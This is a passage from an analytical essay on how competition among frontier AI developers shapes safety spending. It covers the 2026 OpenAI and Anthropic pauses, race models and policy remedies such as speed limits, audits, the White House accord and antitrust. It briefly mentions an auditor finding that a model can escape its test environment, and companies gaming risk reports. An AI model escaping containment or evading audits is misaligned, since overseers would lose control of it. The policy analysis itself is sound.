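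OpenAI had a strong model almost ready to sell, so it could stop training a later model for two weeks without losing any sales for months. The pause would have cost OpenAI much more if it had needed the later model to replace an aging product.

Anthropic's November delay fits this explanation better. Amodei announced the six-week delay 11 days after the company's shares began trading. Anthropic had enough cash then to wait without running short of money, though its lead over rivals was small.

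But Anthropic had also held back a model when it was much poorer. In the summer of 2022, it had about 50 employees and had just trained the first version of Claude. Amodei worried about the consequences of releasing it, including a race to build more dangerous systems, so he chose to continue safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

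### Waiting for others to follow

A developer might slow down because it expects its rivals to do the same. Altman did not seem to be counting on this. He said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. Pachocki was more hopeful, and wrote in September that he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until developers had shared standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*.

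Anthropic's partial pause is good evidence against this explanation, at least for August. Anthropic disclosed the pause only after OpenAI had announced its own, and a company can't persuade its rivals to follow a pause it hasn't told them about. The two companies seem to have responded separately to their own accidents.

By November, Anthropic was openly trying to influence other developers. Amodei said he described its steps because he hoped other companies would find them useful. He also asked for a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days, instead of 14, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a new model speeds up research by 20 percent, developers would lose 12 to 18 days of progress during the longer wait, instead of about three.

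Anthropic therefore accepts the less burdensome restriction on its own and wants the more burdensome one to apply to all its rivals. The race models predict this behavior from a worried developer. It also fits the prospectus, if Anthropic meant that it would not accept large burdens alone.

### Whether restraint is good for business

Yicai quotes online commenters who thought OpenAI's announcement of a safety pause might be marketing, or that developers might start using safety as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily check why OpenAI paused. OpenAI could address the second suspicion by showing independent evaluators how the runs were performing before it stopped them.

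Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may prefer a company that seems to have its models under control. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, WPXI reported. Other news may have contributed, but investors did not appear to punish the company for losing six weeks. If investors reward a developer for delaying, it loses less from the delay than it would in the race models.

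Critics have long suspected that leading developers talk about danger to keep out competitors. In October 2025, White House AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win favorable regulation. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar criticism of Amodei's November essay. He argued that regulating frontier developers would let the leading companies, which have large legal teams, write the rules and shut others out. Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, according to Diario TI. The exemption would protect most start-ups, but one trying to reach the frontier would have to comply once it got close.

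A slowdown by the whole industry would suit whichever company is ahead, because it would keep its lead. Amodei wrote in September that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If a company delays alone, its rivals can use the time to catch up.

Some of the restraint is also hard to explain as publicity. Anthropic waited weeks before telling anyone outside the company about its partial pause. When it did, it had to admit that it had slowed down after arguing that it didn't need to.

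Commercial motives would affect how long the restraint lasts and what form it takes. A company that mainly wants a good reputation will prefer steps outsiders can see, such as delaying a launch, to less visible work, such as fixing flaws in its internal systems. Anthropic has also done a lot of the less visible work. Mathur reports that the company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though it also publicized the total.

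### Which predictions failed

The events of 2026 show that a developer can afford to restore its safety spending alone. OpenAI slowed down while it was losing billions and trailing its main rival in revenue. Anthropic moved researchers from capability work to safety without a guarantee that others would do the same.

A more modest version of the argument was more accurate. It predicts that developers will keep unilateral delays short, continue releasing products and call for larger sacrifices only on the condition that rivals make them too. OpenAI and Anthropic did all three, and Google and Meta did not visibly join them.

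Research also kept accelerating. On September 6, Pachocki warned that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The same day, OpenAI reported that its researchers got 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

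METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. At that speed, Anthropic could stop all research for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 92 weeks at the old speed. The actual delay affects only the training of one model, so it will slow the company less than a full six-week stop would.

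Developers can also spend more on safety while competition still holds that spending down. In the example based on Gan's model, managers would delay by a month only if that reduced hazard by at least 0.083. Suppose that each further month of delay reduces hazard by half as much as the one before. After the July incidents, the managers wait one month, which reduces hazard by 0.10, but not a second, which would reduce it by only 0.05.

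A developer without rivals would keep waiting as long as each extra month reduced hazard by at least 0.0025. It would have waited five months in June and six after the incidents. A developer with rivals would not have waited at all in June and would have waited one month after the incidents. Observers would see a clear improvement, but competition would still shorten the wait by five months, as it did in June.

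No one can observe how long OpenAI or Anthropic would have waited without rivals. It is also unclear whether safety takes a larger share of their resources than it did a year ago, because those resources have grown so quickly.

The changes may not last. OpenAI previously failed to deliver the compute it promised its Superalignment team. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's August effort looked genuine, but said that whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify, Constantin reported. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, instead of case-by-case decisions.

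Anthropic's January deadline will be a useful test if a rival releases a much better model before then. Anthropic would have to choose between starting to train on time and finishing its security work first. Outsiders could judge that choice only if the company published the standards it set for itself before the delay and showed whether it met them.

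## What could give developers more room for safety

The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves in 2026 lasted weeks. Governments, or the developers acting together, could make longer delays feasible by giving each developer more resources or by reducing what it gains from moving fast. Several proposed remedies help with one of these but work against the other.

### The same speed limit for everyone

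A rule that slows every developer equally weakens the pull towards speed, because nobody loses ground by obeying it. In his essay of November 30, Amodei outlined a law of this kind for frontier developers. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI summarize its five parts:

- Developers assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it and when staff start using it, as well as before release. They also disclose serious incidents.
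- A government agency or an approved outside company tests and audits the models. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors do in banks.
- For 60 to 90 days, a much more capable model can't help build its successors, except through safety work. An agency can extend the wait.
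- Regulators can stop the training or use of models that pass set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

Only the last two parts limit speed directly. Amodei prefers limits on ability to a cap on compute, but he has proposed no figures and would have an agency set them. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, reports that on the same day Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit.

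*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by Li Gan, models a race between three developers and suggests why a law might achieve more than voluntary steps. In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent when all three put half their compute into capability research. Gan slows one developer, lets the other two adjust, and compares the result with a rule that slows all three by the same amount.

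| Slowed developer's share of compute for capability research | Rivals' share in response | Probability of catastrophe if one slows | Probability if all three slow | Part of the common rule's benefit that one achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one developer slows down alone, most of the benefit comes from the reduction in its own contribution to the danger. In the first row, the probability would fall to about 61 percent even if the rivals carried on as before, and their partial slowdown lowers it by only another 4 percentage points. By the model's formulas, the slowed developer would also finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the commercial prize would drop from one in three to about 1 percent.

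Rivals might even speed up when one developer shows restraint. With three developers, slight restraint by one slows the others only if the prize is worth more than three times the business that each developer keeps whether or not it wins. With four developers, the prize must be worth more than eight times that business. But in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, competitors respond to a believable promise of caution by slowing down too, according to the University of Chicago.

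Gan's best common rule lengthens the race from 18 months to 69, but it nearly stops capability research. If the rule is allowed to add at most 12 months to the race, the lowest achievable probability of catastrophe is 47 percent.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Anthropic's 14-day wait is far too short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. Even the longer waits would delay progress by less than their total length, because people and older models would continue research during them.

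Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing development, partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first.

A speed limit could also shrink America's lead over China. Scott Alexander estimated that lead at one to two years, so a 12-month delay could use up at least half of it. Amodei proposes slowing China as well, by controlling chip exports and Chinese access to data centers over the internet. Gan's model has no foreign developers, so it can't show whether these controls would be enough.

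Congress had passed no such law by early December. LawAI describes one frontier safety bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as the product of months of negotiation between the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Obernolte had long sought a bill that would override state AI laws. Amodei wants federal law to set only a minimum and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed the rules.

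### Audits without a speed limit

The developers have already agreed to something weaker, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of its text.

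Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and alignment and to keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor must separately check that these controls work. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signers add that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

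The accord does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, so each developer still gains as much from speed as before, and Gan expects the accord not to slow the race. The audits could make development safer without slowing it, but they could also cause some delays that the model leaves out. For example, if an auditor finds that an AI model can escape its test environment, the directors have a reason to hold it back, much as OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests.

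The accord sets no penalties, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, might enforce the accord by punishing companies that break public promises. But a developer could keep every promise in the accord and still race, because none of the promises concerns speed.

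The Cato Institute also welcomes companies' freedom to choose an auditor that has no government license. This avoids the delays of a licensing system, but a company could replace an auditor it found too strict.

Mowshowitz doubts that even the mandatory reports and audits in Amodei's plan would have much effect. He thinks xAI or Meta could easily game a risk report. He also says that evaluators inside the companies have not received the full access they were promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. If so, competition limits outside checks as well as safety budgets, because companies guard that property partly to keep it from rivals.

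### A required share for safety

A rule could instead require each developer to reserve part of its resources for safety. If every developer had to use a quarter of its compute for safety, none could get ahead by using less.

In Gan's model, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. The probability would fall further if developers kept their old speed, but they raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute. They speed up because, once safety work has removed more of the danger, each extra month of delay prevents less harm.

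Gan finds that developers also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If the research yielded knowledge 1.5 times as fast and developers did not speed up, the probability would fall to 51 percent. Because they do, it falls only to 59 percent. When a common speed limit is combined with a 25 percent safety share, the speed limit accounts for almost all of the reduction in this model. The probability is about 6 percent with the speed limit alone and 4.1 percent with both.

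The model probably exaggerates how much a required share would make developers race, because it again lets them leave no compute for customers. A developer that kept 45 percent for customers, as in Gan's starting scenario, would have only 30 percent left for capability research, so the required share would itself slightly limit how fast that research could go.

Regulators would also have to decide what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably fits many definitions, but it also improves sales, so a developer could fill much of its quota with work it would have done anyway. A regulator could count only work on a fixed list, such as monitoring and published research, but developers would then have little reason to pay for useful work left off the list.

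### Fewer developers

Having fewer developers could give each one more resources, as in the Cournot example, and weaken the incentive to rush, as in most cases the race models cover.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. In their model, extra resources lower the risk when there are few developers and raise it when there are many. Dziuda therefore suggests policies that first limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Nobody knows how few developers there would need to be in the real industry for support to lower the risk, so a government that offered it too early could increase the risk instead.

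Consolidation would leave customers paying more and buying less. In the Cournot example, the gap between price and unit cost rises from 25 with three firms to 33 with two and 50 with one, while sales fall from 75 units to 67 and then to 50. The extra profit would not necessarily go to safety, as Meta's low grades suggest.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought considered an extreme way to reduce competition, which is to have a single Western project. This would end racing among Western developers, but it might provoke China to race harder. They were unsure how it would affect security, because one project could concentrate its defenses but would also attract more determined attackers. They leaned against the idea mainly because it would concentrate power. Whoever controlled the project would have no rival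 of similar strength, and few people elsewhere would understand the technology well enough to notice abuse.

Competition for staff can also push developers to change their practices. Employees who object to a company's practices can now threaten to join a rival, and Amodei's recruits can tell the companies they turned down what to change. Neither would be possible if there were only one developer. A regulator could watch two companies more closely than six, which partly answers this objection to having fewer developers, but a government would also find each of the two harder to confront.

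### Cheaper compute and subsidies

Governments could increase the resources available to developers by making compute cheaper. Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager studied this policy in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), using a model in which each developer divides its spending between performance, which helps it compete, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely.

When developers are alike, higher compute prices make them safer only if performance scales faster than safety. If safety scales faster, lower prices make them safer. Suppose a subsidy lets every developer double its work on both performance and safety. If the doubled safety work can control twice as much danger, but the stronger models are three times as dangerous, the subsidy makes the developers less safe.

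Jensen and his co-authors find that a government can make disaster as unlikely as it wants by giving a large enough subsidy to a single developer. But subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often reduces safety. The government would therefore have to pick a much more careful company and support it heavily, which raises the same worries about power as consolidation does.

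A subsidy restricted to safety work could still increase capability research, because a developer can move its own resources between the two. Anthropic, for example, describes its compute as a single pool. If a developer spends 5 units of its own on safety and the government adds 5 more, the developer can move its original 5 to capability research and still report 5 units of safety spending. The government could require the developer to maintain its earlier spending, or fund researchers at universities and non-profits who have no model to sell. Those researchers would need access to the developers' models, which the companies may be reluctant to give.

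### A cautious public project

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also suggest that a government project could enter the race and put safety ahead of speed. Adding a competitor usually makes a race riskier, but developers have less to fear from losing to a careful competitor than to a reckless one.

In the earlier example with a 60 percent risk of disaster, companies race because winning is worth −20 and losing to another company is worth −60. If a public project ran only a 10 percent risk, losing to it would be worth −10, so a private company would rather let the public project win than win itself.

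The private company can act on this only if the public project would win. If another private company is ahead of the project, dropping out helps that rival. The public project therefore has to stay near the frontier, which means competing for the same chips and researchers and driving up their cost for everyone else. It also has to stay cautious, but a government that feared losing to China might tell it to hurry.

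### Publishing every finding

Developers would have less reason to race if they couldn't keep their discoveries to themselves. Gan considers an ideal case in which each developer publishes all its capability findings immediately. Nobody can get ahead, so speed doesn't help anyone win the prize. The developers also all work from the same frontier, and each one's research raises the danger equally for all of them. In this case, they choose the same slow pace that a common rule would set, even without a limit on compute.

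Real publication would fall well short of this, as Gan acknowledges. Companies would publish late or keep some findings private, and each could use its secrets to get ahead. If competition is as strong as Gan assumes, a four-month head start would raise a developer's odds of beating a rival by about a third. Foreign developers, which Gan's model leaves out, could also use the published findings.

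Publishing every developer's discoveries might also reduce the total money available for research, including research on safety. Other companies could then sell similar models for little more than the cost of running them, as the American hosts of Kimi K3 can, and the developers who made the discoveries would struggle to fund further work. Publishing only safety findings would avoid much of this problem and spare companies from repeating each other's work, but they would still compete to build better models.

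### Antitrust law

Developers could agree to limit the pace of AI development without waiting for Congress, but American antitrust law might forbid it. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those that fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Courts could see an agreement to delay better models as a restriction on output.

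Courts also do not let competitors defend limits on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected that defense. AI developers would face a similar problem if they told a court that competition was making their models unsafe.

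Agreements to slow innovation have also led to legal trouble. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the major American car makers, alleging that their joint research agreement had delayed pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

Safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and standard-setting. The accord's signers agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Gan notes that even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

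Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) included the reply that companies should stop pretending they need antitrust law suspended so they can "form a cartel". The risk of a cartel is real, because executives who meet to discuss release dates could easily discuss prices too.

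Congress could allow developers to make agreements on safety and the pace of research while keeping the ban on fixing prices, wages or market shares. It could also require a delay by law. Developers would then be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with each other, and antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a law.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, argued in September that developers don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). A developer acting alone doesn't need permission, as Anthropic showed in November, but in Gan's table, acting alone achieves less than a third of what a common rule would.

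### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks's main objection to Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture", where companies shape regulation to serve themselves. He says the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but start-ups can't. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that protect them from competition, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

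Fixed costs weigh more on small companies. If complying cost $50 million a year, it would take 10 percent of revenue at a company with sales of $500 million, but only about 0.15 percent of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic's answer is to exempt smaller companies, and in June 2026 it proposed detailed thresholds for doing so, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The rules would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

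Sacks also argues that the rules don't suit the many small custom models that businesses now use. The Axios article replies that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. This reply conflicts somewhat with Anthropic's, because exempting more small companies makes a law look less like regulatory capture but also leaves more potentially dangerous models unregulated. Anthropic would review the thresholds every year and eventually base them on what a model can do instead of the compute used to train it. A small company with a dangerous model might then have to comply.

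Companies can also have an honest reason to ask for rules that bind their rivals. Bueno de Mesquita points out that common constraints reduce the pressure on each company to sacrifice safety to keep up. A developer that wanted to be careful and one that wanted to keep out competitors would both ask for regulation, so the request is weak evidence of either motive. The details of the rules are better evidence. A developer seeking protection from competitors would prefer expensive paperwork that hardly slows its own research, while one seeking more time for safety would accept limits on its strongest models. Amodei's plan includes both paperwork and limits, but nobody can tell how much the limits would slow Anthropic until an agency sets the levels of ability at which they apply.

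Rules shaped by the leading AI companies to benefit themselves could even reduce the pressure to race by keeping out new frontier developers. In Gan's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent with three developers and 81 percent with four. But the protected companies would have higher profits to spend on lobbying, which could weaken the safety rules that justified keeping competitors out. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Legislators would still need technical advice from people who have trained frontier models, and most of them work for the companies that the law would restrain.
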